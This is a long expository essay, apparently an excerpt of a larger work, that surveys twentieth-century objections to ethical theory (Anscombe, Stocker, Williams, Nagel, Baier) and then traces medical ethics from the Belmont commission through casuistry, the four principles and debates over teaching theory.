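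Philosophers admired Anscombe's paper but did not take its advice. Richter begins *The Incoherence of the Moral 'Ought'* (1995) by remarking that her paper seems clearly to have failed in its task. Some critics reject its historical claims. Irwin, a historian of ethics, argued in 2023 that Anscombe misinterpreted what the medieval Scholastics thought about "ought" and obligation. Her account also fits awkwardly with the views of the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, a devout Christian. He wrote in 1625 that natural law would have some validity even if there were no God, so he evidently did not think that obligation made sense only as a divine command.

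Others have given moral wrongness a meaning that needs no lawgiver. Hooker (2018), in *Moral theory and its role in everyday moral thought and action*, ties it to the reactions that are appropriate when someone does wrong without an excuse, which are guilt in that person and resentment or indignation in others. Breaking the rules of a club or of etiquette doesn't necessarily warrant any of these. Hooker claims that the feeling is *warranted*, and people can give reasons for and against that, so he has a reply if Anscombe objects that this is the special feeling over again. Scanlon's contractualism supplies one kind of reason. Anscombe had objected to basing obligation on a contract because nobody can enter a contract without knowing it. Scanlon avoids this problem by relying on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, whether or not anyone has agreed to them.

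She also complained that neither Kant nor Mill had explained how to decide which description of an act matters. Every act has many true descriptions. When the driver takes the bleeding stranger to hospital, the driver breaks a promise and also saves a life. Nobody can apply a rule until they have decided which description matters, and this is a difficulty for any theory that tests acts by rules. It does not affect an act utilitarian, who counts all the effects however anyone describes the act, and Ross would say that both descriptions matter.

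Even if Anscombe was right about "ought", her argument would not remove theory from ethics. She hoped that philosophers would eventually explain what a virtue is and why people need virtues to flourish, which is a large theoretical project. Her paper helped revive virtue ethics, which Hooker now lists among the moral theories.

### Stocker's hospital visit

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, considered what happens to people who act for the reasons that their theories supply. Suppose you are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith crosses the whole city to visit you again. You tell him what a good friend he is, and he protests that he always tries to do his duty, or whatever he thinks is best. You take this for modesty, but as you talk you realise that he means it literally. He has come because he considers it his duty, or perhaps because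 he knows nobody who needs cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up, rather than because you are friends.

Smith visits the patient as several theories recommend, and for the reason they give, but something is still missing. Stocker argued that friendship and love involve acting for the other person's sake. Someone who visits to increase the total good values the patient as a source of that good, so any other patient who provided as much would do equally well. A person who accepts the theory must therefore either act on it and have no real friends, or have friends and live with a split between what moves them and what they believe justifies their conduct. Stocker called this split schizophrenia, though not in the medical sense.

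Moore's theory counts friendship as good in itself, but Stocker thought it had the same problem, because a person who aims at friendship in general still overlooks the particular friend. He extended the criticism to rule utilitarianism and to theories of duty.

The usual reply is that a theory states what makes acts right and need not supply anyone's motives. Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) develops this reply by comparing two husbands. John explains his devotion to Anne by saying that people should help each other when they are specially placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might well be hurt by this explanation. Juan says that he loves Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can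 have marriages like his, which nobody could if they were always asking who had the greatest need.

Juan is what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. He doesn't act for the sake of the general good at home, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Stocker had already objected that a person who believes love needs further justification can go on loving only through something like self-deception. Railton answered with the example of a competitive tennis player whose coach tells him he will win more if he stops thinking about winning and becomes absorbed in the game. The player does so, comes to love the game for itself, and never has to hide from himself that he also wants to win.

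Railton also imagined a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people reason as Kantians do. A consequentialist would then have good reason to convert everyone to Kantianism, but that would not make consequentialism false. Williams had suggested that a theory is in trouble if its supporters should stop thinking in its terms. Railton replied that people can have reasons to stop believing something true.

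Cocking and Oakley (1995) think that Railton has misplaced the problem. They argue that Juan is a doubtful friend or husband because of the condition that governs his relationship, whatever his motives are from day to day. Railton's defence is that nearly all commitments depend on something and can still be genuine. That seems right about some conditions. We don't think less of a friend who would end the friendship on learning that we had committed a murder, but we probably would think less of one who would end it as soon as befriending somebody else would do slightly more good. On Railton's account, Juan would not do this, because the best characters are too steady to reconsider their attachments for small gains. But if a small gain were available, Juan would have to admit that staying with Linda was wrong.

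*The Alienation Objection*, an article on the educational website utilitarianism.net, sets out a different defence, due to Richard Yetter Chappell. On his view, overall well-being matters only because each individual matters, so a utilitarian can visit a friend just to cheer that friend up, without being moved by anything as abstract as the general good. Most people care more about their friends than about strangers, but a utilitarian can say that they should care more about strangers rather than less about friends. This gives Smith a much better motive but no loyalty, since he still has a stronger reason to visit a stranger whom he could cheer up slightly more.

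The argument therefore does some damage to utilitarianism, even when utilitarians treat it only as a criterion, but less to theory in general. Motilal (2015), in *Is Ethical Theory Opposed to Moral Practice?*, points out that Stocker wanted better theories, in which the same considerations could be both reasons and motives. A theory that counted the needs of one's friends as a basic reason to act would satisfy him on this point.

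### George, Jim and integrity

Williams presented his best-known objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In one of his two cases, George is a chemist in poor health who can't find work, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will go on anyway, and that the man who would otherwise get the job would pursue it much more zealously.

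In the other case, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America and arrives in a small town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians, chosen at random, to discourage protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, the captain's men will kill all twenty.

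A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams doubted that George should take the job. He thought that Jim should probably shoot, but that this was not obvious, and that utilitarians had left out much of what makes the choice hard. If Jim refuses, the captain, not Jim, kills twenty people. Utilitarians give no weight in itself to the difference between what I do and what somebody else does because I refused. Anscombe had traced a related idea to Sidgwick, who held people responsible for every consequence they foresaw, whether or not they intended it. She imagined a man who must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he could no longer support a child. On Sidgwick's view, he must weigh the loss of support as if he were abandoning the child on purpose.

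George's case shows what Williams meant by integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is. A utilitarian counts it as one satisfaction among many, and if other people's actions turn the total against it, George must set it aside. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of someone, because it cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from.

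A utilitarian can say that nineteen lives matter more than whether Jim feels his hands are clean. Williams replied that calling this feeling mere squeamishness already assumes that utilitarianism is correct. Railton objected that people often acquire their deepest commitments when young, from their family or class, and that a person who never examines them lacks autonomy. His point is fair, since fanatics have deep commitments too. Sophie Grace Chappell argued in a 2007 paper, which PhilPapers summarises, that the integrity objection rests on another of Williams's views, that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with motives they already have. She found that view questionable and preferred to base the objection on autonomy.

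Treating utilitarianism as only a criterion doesn't help George, because his refusal is still wrong by that criterion. A utilitarian has to defend that verdict, but other theorists can avoid it. As Motilal describes, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a "hybrid" theory in which people may always do what produces the most good but do not always have to. Under that theory, George may turn the job down.

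Williams also used the argument against Kantians, because they too sometimes require people to give up the projects that give their lives a point. The objection seems too strong here, since almost everyone believes, with or without a theory, that a man should abandon his life's work if it turns out to depend on cheating his neighbours.

### Thick concepts

Words such as "cruel", "courageous" and "treacherous" both describe and evaluate. Williams called the concepts they express thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "good", "right" and "ought". Someone who calls a remark cruel tells us something about the remark and its victim, and also gives a reason against making it. People who share the concept can usually agree about when it applies.

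In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that moral theorists reduce the variety of ethical ideas without good reason. They look for very general considerations with little specific content, so that they can treat other reasons as applications of them. A utilitarian, for example, explains what is wrong with cruelty by the suffering it causes. Williams thought the trouble with modern life is that we have too few ethical ideas and that we should look after the ones we have, whereas theorists tend to assume that we have too many and that some are probably prejudices.

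Williams also questioned the authority of the simplified system. *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?* (Cueni and Queloz, 2021) reports his answers to two arguments for having a system. The first is that people need one to resolve conflicts between values. He replied that they can do this rationally by using judgement in each case. The second is that reason itself requires a system, which he thought showed an exaggerated idea of rationality.

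Theorists often answer that without general principles we could not criticise prejudice. Williams agreed that a racist may break a formal rule about applying reasons equally, but thought this was hardly what is wrong with racism. He recommended looking more closely at what people are really doing in the particular case, whose interests it serves, and whether they would believe their stated reasons if it did not suit them to. Most successful criticism of discrimination has probably worked this way.

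But thick concepts can carry prejudices too. When Anscombe suggested words to replace "morally wrong", she included "unchaste". Many people now reject the evaluation in that word, and to explain why, they have to ask in thinner terms whether there is anything bad about the conduct.

Hooker adds that it can be hard to tell whether a thick concept applies, for example whether it is unkind to tell your brother that his new grey beard makes him look ten years older, or disloyal to correct a friend who exaggerates her achievements a little. He thinks people often answer by trying out principles, such as that an act cannot be unkind to someone if it is done purely for their benefit and is in fact best for them. Asking which of several such principles is correct already amounts to some theorising.

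The charge of reduction applies most clearly to act utilitarianism. Hooker observes that traditional act-consequentialists keep words like "dishonest" for everyday use but leave them out of the full explanation of why an act is wrong. Rule-consequentialists, contractualists, virtue ethicists and pluralists use most of these concepts in their explanations, and a virtue ethicist can make courage and honesty the basis of the theory.

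### Nagel's five kinds of value

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a kind of pluralism in "The Fragmentation of Value", an essay in *Mortal Questions* (1979). He distinguished five kinds of value that can conflict: obligations to particular people or institutions, such as those that come from a promise or from being a parent; general rights, which limit what we may do to anyone; utility, which covers the effects of what we do on everyone's welfare; perfectionist ends, such as scientific discovery or great art, which have a value beyond their usefulness; and commitment to one's own projects, which gives a person reasons that others do not share.

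Nagel held that nobody can rank these kinds of value on one scale, because they arise from different points of view. A person can consider a situation as one individual among billions, as somebody's friend or parent, or as the person who will have to live with having done the act. He saw no reason to expect these points of view to reduce to a single one. Like Ross, he relied on judgement to settle conflicts. He compared the search for one general theory of right action to a search for one general theory of what to believe, which nobody thinks we need before we can form reasonable beliefs.

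Consequentialists can accept several values. Railton proposed a list that included happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty, each with its own weight, and called an act right if it contributed most to the weighted sum. This accommodates Nagel's perfectionist ends but handles rights and promises less well. On Nagel's view, a person's right not to be killed means that I must not kill, even if my killing one person would prevent two other killings. A consequentialist who adds respect for rights to the list will weigh the two killings against the one and recommend killing the one person.

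Nagel's essay argues against monism, and theorists who accept several principles can agree with it. Writing it did not turn Nagel against theory permanently. Hooker cites the 1979 essay as an example of pluralism and lists Nagel's 1991 book *Equality and Partiality* among the works of contractualists.

### Baier and Chappell on practice and data

Annette Baier (1929–2012), who was born in New Zealand and taught at Pittsburgh, doubted that people's moral practices need a theory to support them. In *Postures of the Mind* (1985), she wrote that students in a typical course on medical or business ethics learn several theories and see that they give different guidance. She compared this to a course in comparative religion, after which many students lose faith in all the religions. She thought people learn morality from their upbringing and from one another, and can reflect on it and improve it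 without first deriving it from principles.

Stanley Clarke and Evan Simpson collected papers by Baier, Williams and others in *Anti-Theory in Ethics and Moral Conservatism* (1989). Clarke and Simpson themselves held that moral practice comes first and that theory does not supply its foundation. This view invites the charge of conservatism, because if existing practice needs no justification from outside, it is not clear how anyone could show that a whole practice, such as slavery, is wrong. Baier could answer that practices contain the means to criticise them. Slave-owners already knew what it meant to separate a family, and opponents of slavery asked them to apply that knowledge to the families they owned.

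Working philosophers seem to argue without appealing to a theory more often than one might expect. DeGrazia (2023), in *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm*, reports that in his experience the most powerful ethical arguments rarely appeal to one. A person can instead start from a norm that nearly everyone accepts and show that it has consequences people had overlooked. Singer's own argument about poverty starts from the norm that one should pull a drowning child out of a pond, which few people deny. Such arguments are good evidence that ethical argument does not need a complete theory, although someone may still want to know why the norm holds.

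Sophie Grace Chappell attacked moral theory more directly in *Ethics Beyond Moral Theory* (2009). She complained that theorists hunt for a single "Master Factor", such as utility, universalisability or virtue, and suspected that they do so in imitation of science. Yet good scientists respect their data even when the data are messy. Her example was Singer's argument that killing a newborn is not equivalent to killing a person, because newborns have no sense of themselves as existing over time. Chappell thought that a moral perception as firm as our horror at infanticide should count against the theory. She also noted that theorists give little room to love, which is central to how most people decide what to do.

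Singer distrusts such reactions, as he had made clear in criticizing Rawls, and horror has often been mistaken. Many people once felt it just as strongly at marriages between people of different races. Chappell therefore has to say which reactions to trust, and a theory is one possible way to do that. Her objection about a single factor also does not apply to Ross, who lists several duties.

### What defenders think theory is for

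The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied to Williams in "Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory" (2000). As Cueni and Queloz report, she teased him for assuming that without theory we would be left with "people like Bernard Williams", energetic critics of themselves and everyone else. In her view, most lives are already full of crude, badly thought-out theories, and we need good ones to drive them out. A theory can also correct for self-interest, and it puts ethical ideas into a form that can shape laws and institutions.

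Someone who believes that people always get what they deserve has a theory of this crude kind. Nussbaum seems right that such beliefs do harm, and that it helps to state them clearly. But people can often refute a bad theory with a counterexample, such as a child born with a painful disease, without having to produce a better one.

Hooker defends moral theory as a way to answer the question "Why?" Suppose you are competing for a job with another strong candidate. You could get away with spreading lies about him, but it never occurs to you. If a child asks why not, you can say that it is wrong to lie, especially when the lie harms someone. If the child then asks why lying is wrong, Hooker cannot see how you could answer without admitting that you don't know or referring to a moral theory, which he defines as an ultimate answer to questions of this kind. Asking why can also reveal inconsistency,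 because people who have to say why a difference between two acts matters may find that they ignored the same difference elsewhere.

An opponent can stop explaining earlier. "Because it would ruin his chances, and he has done nothing to you" sounds like a complete answer, and a child who keeps asking may not have understood it. Hooker can reply that the answer relies on a general principle, that harming people who have done nothing to you is wrong. But that principle falls short of a theory of everything that is right and wrong. Prichard and Ross both thought that explanations end with several such principles.

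Hooker also quotes Williams's remark that ethical theorists believe philosophy can determine "how we should think in ethics". In reply, he distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, and points out that even philosophers who consider all moral requirements myths often recommend that people go on thinking in moral terms, because doing so is useful.

### Is there really a conflict?

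Some defenders reply that the critics have attacked only one narrow kind of theory. Motilal uses the philosopher Brian Leiter's distinction between two groups of critics. "Theory critics" such as Baier object to the aims of reducing all value to a single source and finding a mechanical procedure for answering ethical questions. Others, such as Stocker, object to what particular theories say, or to the weight they give to moral demands. Few theorists now seek a mechanical procedure. Hooker insists that nobody can apply any moral theory without judgement, and cites Rawls and Scanlon in support.

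Nick Fotion made this reply the basis of a book, *Theory vs. Anti-Theory in Ethics: A Misconceived Conflict* (2014). He argued that both sides have in mind what he calls strong theory. A strong theory organises and justifies moral views, generates norms that apply universally, and includes a procedure for arriving at them. It is complete, meaning that it can handle every ethical problem. It also competes with other theories for first place and cannot be replaced once established. Fotion found that most of the existing theories he examined fail at least one of these conditions. Just war theory applies only to war, for example, and Rawls's theory only to justice. He proposed that philosophers accept "weak" theories, which do not claim to be complete, first or irreplaceable, and use several of them together.

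In a review of *Theory vs. Anti-theory in Ethics*, Hämäläinen praises the book for showing how theories can work together, but rejects its diagnosis. Fotion never says who believes in strong theory, and by his own account several of the theorists he names do not have one. More importantly, the critics' doubts also apply to weak theories. As Fotion describes them, the critics think human situations and cultures vary too much for one theory to cover, which counts against any theory that generates universal norms, even one that makes only modest claims to completeness.

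Hämäläinen thinks Fotion also missed what the critics wanted to do instead. Baier wanted philosophers to work with anthropologists, psychologists and historians "to find out what actual morality is", and to read novels to see how it might change. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor complained that theories of obligation leave out the good, but he also argued that they depend on an idea of the good, which their authors don't notice because they believe they have separated obligation from the good. If Taylor is right, adding a theory of the good life would not repair a theory of obligation.

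Hämäläinen's criticism seems right about Baier and Taylor. Fotion's argument works better against Leiter's version of the complaint, since a theory that leaves room for judgement and for other theories is neither mechanical nor obviously reductive. Joe Roussos has since objected that both sides borrow the idea of a theory from science but overlook the role of models in science.

### Where the demand for theory comes from

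Cueni and Queloz ask why people want an ethical theory. They look for the practical need behind what they call "the Demand", the wish to state values explicitly, make them consistent and justify them in words. People with different values get in one another's way, so a society needs somebody with the power to settle conflicts. Others will resent that power as mere force unless they regard it as legitimate. In a small community they may trust a judge they know personally, but in a large modern society they can't rely on such trust, so they need to be able to check that officials decide reasonably and impartially. Officials therefore have to give reasons and apply them consistently.

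The Demand can be stronger or weaker, depending on who has to justify what, and to whom. In its strongest form, everyone must be able to decide every conceivable case, consistently with every other conceivable case, in terms that make sense to anyone. Utilitarians and Kantians try to do something close to this. The need that Cueni and Queloz describe supports a much weaker version, in which people in public authority must decide the cases that actually arise, consistently with earlier cases, in terms that make sense to the members of their community. Even the United States Supreme Court faces no stronger requirement, since it waits for real cases and tries not to decide more than it has to.

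Williams himself described circumstances in which it would be reasonable to aim at a theory. People would have to be committed to living together and more determined to agree than to express their different outlooks. They would also have to refuse to let one set of beliefs prevail, and want public principles that would also govern later disputes. Cueni and Queloz point out that no actual democracy is like this, because citizens accept being outvoted.

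The Demand has drawbacks in private life. Williams thought a worthwhile life includes feeling more than one can say and understanding more than one can explain. In a well-known example, a man can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife *and* because morality permits it in such situations, he has, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Cueni and Queloz still see a place for the Demand in private life, since a person who campaigns to change the law needs arguments that others can check. They think each society has to work out the balance in practice.

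Their account explains well why a hospital or a court needs stated principles but a friend does not. It is open to question on two points. First, governments make decisions that affect foreigners and future generations, who don't belong to the community and may not share its concepts. If officials owe these people a justification too, they need more general terms, which brings them closer to theory. Second, explaining why people want theories does not establish whether any theory is true.

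### How far the arguments reach

Only two of the arguments threaten every theory of right and wrong. Anscombe's argument would do so if "morally wrong" had no meaning without a lawgiver, but that claim and her history are both doubtful. Baier's argument shows that people can live and argue well without a theory. This counts against any claim that ethical inquiry consists in applying one, but a theory could be true even if nobody needed it, just as people spoke grammatically before anyone wrote a grammar.

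The rest are objections to particular kinds of theory, and utilitarians have the most to answer. They can accept Stocker's point about motives, but they still have to say that George was wrong to refuse the job and that a friend is in principle replaceable. Nagel, Williams on thick concepts, and Chappell on the Master Factor give reasons to doubt that one value or principle underlies all the others, and Ross would have agreed.

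Together, these arguments make a good case against treating any one theory as the whole of ethics, but they do not show that moral judgements follow no general principles. To rule out even a list of principles like Ross's, a critic would have to argue that a feature such as breaking a promise can count against one act but not another.

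## 1974 to the present: medical ethics without an agreed theory

### The commission on research subjects

Baier thought that people could argue well about morality without a theory. A national commission on the protection of people who take part in medical and behavioural research, which the US Congress set up in 1974, had to do so on a deadline. According to Bioethics Today's *In Memoriam*, a tribute to the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, Congress acted because of scandals such as the government's study of untreated syphilis in hundreds of African American men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The commission had to recommend when researchers could use people such as young children and prisoners as subjects, and to identify the ethical principles behind such research.

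Stephen Toulmin (1922–2009), a British philosopher who worked for the commission, described its work in *Equity and Principles* (1982). Five of the eleven members were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. They nearly always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, and never split into scientists against the rest, although many onlookers had expected conflicting opinions and one had joked about deciding matters of eternal principle by "a six to five vote". The members managed this as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones.

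The members began to disagree when they asked which principles justified their conclusions. Catholics gave Catholic principles and humanists gave humanist ones. In Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". He thought they were surer of their shared judgements, such as those about the consent researchers need before studying five-year-olds, than of any of the principles. He began to suspect that principles connect moral judgements with a person's other beliefs, and do not support those judgements at all. On this view, we learn more about Catholicism than about ethics from Catholic principles.

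The members shared no theory, so their inquiry did not consist in applying one. A utilitarian could still say that all eleven had learned, in different ways, to recognise what benefits people.

Toulmin's account also leaves out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, which the commission published in its *Belmont Report*. Beauchamp, who drafted the document as staff philosopher, recalled the process in an interview for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). He thought he had received "the dregs" of the assignments because he was new. The members told him to take out Kant and Mill, and their discussions of the text in session filled fewer than 100 pages of transcript. He kept checking his drafts against the commission's other reports so that the principles would not contradict the members' earlier reasoning.

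So the principles partly had to fit the decisions, as Toulmin's story suggests. But the commission's members agreed on the principles and disagreed mainly about their basis. Albert Jonsen, an ethicist who sat on the commission, said in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that the members believed in principles but worked case by case.

### Casuistry and the four principles

Toulmin and Jonsen concluded that moral reasoning should start from cases, an idea they developed in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In a 2004 interview for HHS, Toulmin said the book grew out of their time with the commission. Casuistry is the practice of settling hard cases by comparing them with clear ones. It flourished among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but its reputation suffered after the French writer Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of finding an excuse for almost anything.

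A casuist begins with a paradigm, a case whose verdict hardly anyone doubts, and arranges other cases by how far they differ from it. At each step the casuist asks whether the difference is large enough to change the verdict. The conclusions are usually probable rather than certain.

Beauchamp and the religious ethicist James Childress drew another lesson, that people with different theories can share principles of a middling generality. They were an example themselves, since Beauchamp leaned towards rule utilitarianism and Childress towards a theory of duties. They published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979, having written much of it while Beauchamp was drafting the *Belmont Report*. Beauchamp thought the commission had made a "mishmash" of respect for persons by mixing in considerations of benefit and harm. The book separates four principles:

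- respect for autonomy, or letting people make their own informed choices;
- non-maleficence, or not causing harm;
- beneficence, or preventing harm and doing good;
- justice, or sharing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

All four principles are prima facie, like Ross's duties, and none outranks the others. In their original proposal, which they quote in Bioethics Today's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the two men promised to use the principles to resolve cases and to test the principles against those cases. This is close to what Rawls recommended, except that they did not expect it to produce a theory. Shea (2019) describes the approach as something of a standard in bioethics classrooms and in medicine.

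### A patient who refuses blood

Suppose the driver gets the bleeding stranger to hospital. She is a Jehovah's Witness who believes that God forbids blood transfusions, and she refuses one. She is competent, meaning that she can understand the choice and make it. She knows that she will almost certainly die without the blood and almost certainly recover with it.

A doctor who applied utilitarianism would compare the results. The transfusion might give her forty more years, which she could come to enjoy. The doctor would weigh this against her horror at what was done and the danger that other Witnesses will stay away from hospitals. Many utilitarians conclude that doctors should respect such refusals as a policy. But the verdict depends on forecasts and on which version of the theory is correct, an old dispute that the doctor would have to settle in the emergency room. If well-being is pleasure,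 her later enjoyment counts in full, and a transfusion that nobody else ever heard about might be right. If well-being is getting what one wants, her refusal counts for much more.

A casuist would compare the Witness's case with clearer ones. Nearly everyone agrees that a competent man with advanced cancer may refuse another round of chemotherapy, and that doctors should transfuse an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows. Most people would also say that doctors should transfuse a six-year-old whose parents object. The Witness resembles the cancer patient because she understands the choice and it concerns her own body. Like the child, she has far more to lose than the cancer patient does, but the child has no settled convictions. So the casuist would probably accept her refusal.

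The conclusion depends heavily on the details. If she asks for the blood once her husband has left the room, or if blood loss has confused her, she is more like the patients whom doctors should treat. It also depends on which case the casuist starts from. One who began with a despairing man whom a policeman pulls back from a bridge might decide that the doctors should save her.

Under the four principles, respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal and beneficence favours the transfusion. Non-maleficence counts against forcing a transfusion on a woman who believes the blood will harm her spiritually. Justice hardly matters, though it might if small children depended on her.

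Beauchamp and Childress offer two ways to decide the case. The doctors can specify a principle, narrowing it until it applies to the case. "Respect autonomy" might become "respect a competent adult's informed refusal of treatment, even if she will die, as long as this does not endanger others". Or they can balance the principles by judging which matters more in this situation. Either way, they would probably let her refuse.

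### Clouser and Gert's objection

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990, as a criticism. Annoni's *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (2026) follows their argument through the later version they wrote with Charles Culver. They argued that a utilitarian who finds Mill's principle of utility hard to apply can go back to the theory it summarises, but that the four principles summarise no theory. They wrote that the principles "provide a guide only when no guide is needed", and thought they were only chapter headings, a checklist of things worth remembering.

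They also thought that each principle took the main concern of a different thinker and dropped the rest: autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill, justice from Rawls, and non-maleficence from Gert himself. Doctors then learn fragments of incompatible theories and use whichever appeals most in a given case.

Beauchamp and Childress try to answer the charge that their principles are empty with specification, a method they took from the philosopher Henry Richardson. Clouser, Gert and Culver accepted that any general norm needs refining but objected that the four principles do not determine which refinement is correct. Suppose one hospital adopts the rule about informed refusal given above, and another tells its doctors to respect a refusal unless a routine treatment would almost certainly save the patient. Both have specified respect for autonomy, yet the Witness would die in the first hospital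 and receive blood against her will in the second. Patients could not know in advance what the principle requires.

Gert's alternative treats morality as a public system that everyone subject to it can understand, with rules against causing harm, such as the rules against killing and lying. Someone who wants to break a rule must describe the situation in terms that anyone could follow, then ask what would happen if everybody knew that people could break the rule in such situations. This works rather well for the Witness. Few people would want doctors in general to be allowed to force treatment on competent adults, because they could be the next patient themselves. This explains the verdict better than "autonomy outweighs beneficence", which mostly restates it.

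However, if reasonable people would disagree about allowing the act, Gert classes it as controversial and leaves the decision open. These are the cases in which people most need guidance, and in which Clouser and Gert had called the four principles useless. A theory behind the rules helps explain the clear cases, but it does not obviously settle more of the hard ones.

They also complained that the four principles blur the difference between what morality requires and what it only encourages. Gert counted preventing harm as an ideal rather than a rule because nobody can help everyone all the time, whereas everyone can obey a rule against killing at all times and towards all people. This seems right about helping strangers but less so about doctors, whose job includes helping particular patients. Annoni agrees that principlism lacks a theoretical foundation, but argues that medical ethics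 needs the duties of professional roles as well as an account of common morality.

Beauchamp and Childress partly conceded to their critics. Their first three editions did not mention a common morality, but from the fourth, in 1994, they presented the principles as part of one, meaning a set of norms that human communities share. They denied that it has a deep structure for philosophers to discover. Childress and Beauchamp (2022) defended this view against critics who deny that any such morality exists.

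The two lessons from the commission have also converged. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, Jonsen later accepted that principles help justify judgements, and Beauchamp and Childress accepted that casuistry helps people formulate and apply principles.

### How much agreement on cases shows

*Society's Choices*, a 1995 volume from the US National Academies, treats the commission's agreement as a type of overlapping consensus, in which people reach the same position from different premises. Such agreement is better evidence that a conclusion is correct when people reach it independently, and the commission's members may not have done so. They lived in the same country at the same time, and all knew about Tuskegee. Beauchamp doubted that the commission would have existed without the civil rights movement. Catholics and humanists who have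 absorbed the same lessons from recent history will agree about a good deal, even if their principles differ.

Toulmin's own history of Roman law strengthens this worry. In early Rome, he wrote, priests called pontiffs settled disputes without citing any rule. Rome was then a small community with a common tradition, and people trusted the pontiffs. Explicit rules became necessary as the city grew and took in foreign peoples, much as Cueni and Queloz describe for modern societies. If judgement without rules works this way, the commission's success shows what people with a common tradition can do, but it is weaker evidence about people without one. A common tradition can also be a bad one, since the doctors who kept the Tuskegee study going for forty years evidently agreed with each other.

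Another doubt, that the members agreed only because their cases were easy, is not quite fair. Their first topic was research on fetuses, soon after the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling on abortion. They also did not always agree. In the 2004 interview Toulmin remembered perhaps two of the eleven dissenting on each topic.

But the abortion debate of the same years went very differently. Toulmin blamed appeals to principle, because an unqualified right to life and an unqualified right to choose leave nothing to discuss. That is probably part of the explanation. The opponents also disagree about whether abortion resembles killing a baby or declining to lend someone the use of one's body, so comparing it with clear cases like these will not help them.

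People who agree for different reasons can also reach different conclusions later. Two commissioners might both want to restrict research in prisons, one because she thinks prisoners cannot consent freely, the other because he thinks it unfair that they carry the risks of research that benefits everyone else. They would sign the same recommendation. But if someone then proposed a study of a disease that mainly affects prisoners, the commissioner worried about fairness might approve it while the one worried about consent still objected. A committee can put off this disagreement for a long time, which may be good enough for a public body but not for someone who wants to know why the restriction is right.

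Jonsen also thought that telling people to balance several principles, with no fixed order among them, invites them to find exceptions that suit them. Pascal had made much the same complaint about the Jesuits.

### Applying theories in classrooms and journals

Many courses in medical ethics still begin with utilitarianism and Kant, as if students would go on to apply them. Lawlor (2007), in *Moral theories in teaching applied ethics*, argued that introductory courses should say very little about moral theories. Medical students have limited time for ethics, so they either get lost in fine distinctions or learn a caricature that they dismiss as ridiculous. They may also decide that the answer depends on which theory one picks, which Lawlor compares to choosing a card from a deck that a philosopher holds out.

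Lawlor's deeper argument is that it makes little sense to look for the one correct theory before answering particular moral questions, because most of those questions are far easier to answer. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that doctors should not kill one healthy person to give his organs to two others, although utilitarians and their opponents explain this differently. Similarly, a physicist who wants to understand motion should study motion rather than look for a theory of everything.

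The comparison is fair, but in physics a more general theory can also correct a narrower one, as relativity corrected Newton's account of motion. Lawlor allows for this to some extent. He does not object to philosophers looking for a unifying principle, and he accepts that the results may sometimes clarify a smaller problem.

David Benatar replied in *Moral theories may have some role in teaching applied ethics* (2007) that Lawlor had overlooked at least two uses for theories. First, students rely on theoretical assumptions without noticing, as when they argue that abortion should be legal because banning it drives women to back-street abortionists. If they know what consequentialism is, they can recognise the assumption and learn that people dispute it. Second, students hold weaker opinions about theories than about abortion, so they can practise reasoning about theories with more open minds.

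Lawlor (2008), in *Against moral theories*, answered that anyone can care about consequences without being a consequentialist. A teacher can ask whether consequences are all that matters, or use the philosopher David Oderberg's example of someone who proposes that the state take over contract killing because amateurs do it messily. Lawlor added that students can practise on less heated practical topics, and that strong opinions may help, since people work harder to resolve a contradiction between two things they care about.

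Benatar (2009), in *Teaching moral theories is an option*, pointed out that he had never said theories were the only way to get these benefits. By then there was not much left to argue about, since Lawlor had shown that a teacher can do without theories and Benatar had shown that using them is still an option. Saunders (2010), in *How to teach moral theories in applied ethics*, suggested starting with cases and building up to a comparison of theories, which would avoid most of the problems Lawlor had raised.

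Researchers face a version of the same choice. In *The normative background of empirical-ethical research*, Salloch, Wäscher and colleagues (2015) noticed that authors in applied ethics rarely explain why they use one theory rather than another, although the choice can determine their conclusions. They ask researchers to choose openly, partly by how well a theory fits the problem and the study's design. Openness is an improvement, but fitting a study's design is no reason to think a theory true. The advice therefore makes sense only if theories are something like tools, a view that others in medical ethics have since developed.

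DeGrazia argued in 2023 that good ethical arguments rarely apply a theory, and gave three reasons. First, nobody knows which theory is correct. Second, theories are often too abstract to decide a case. For example, an emergency department cannot use Kant's formula about treating people as ends to decide whether to see the sickest patients first or those most likely to benefit. Third, a writer who starts from a theory will persuade only readers who already accept it.

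His examples of what people do instead include Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. Thomson asks the reader to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use the reader's kidneys for nine months. Most people think disconnecting him is permissible, and Thomson argues that many abortions are similar. Another example is an article on health insurance that uses Canadian figures to argue that the United States could cover everyone without spending more. Its argument relies only on two aims that most readers share and some facts they did not know.

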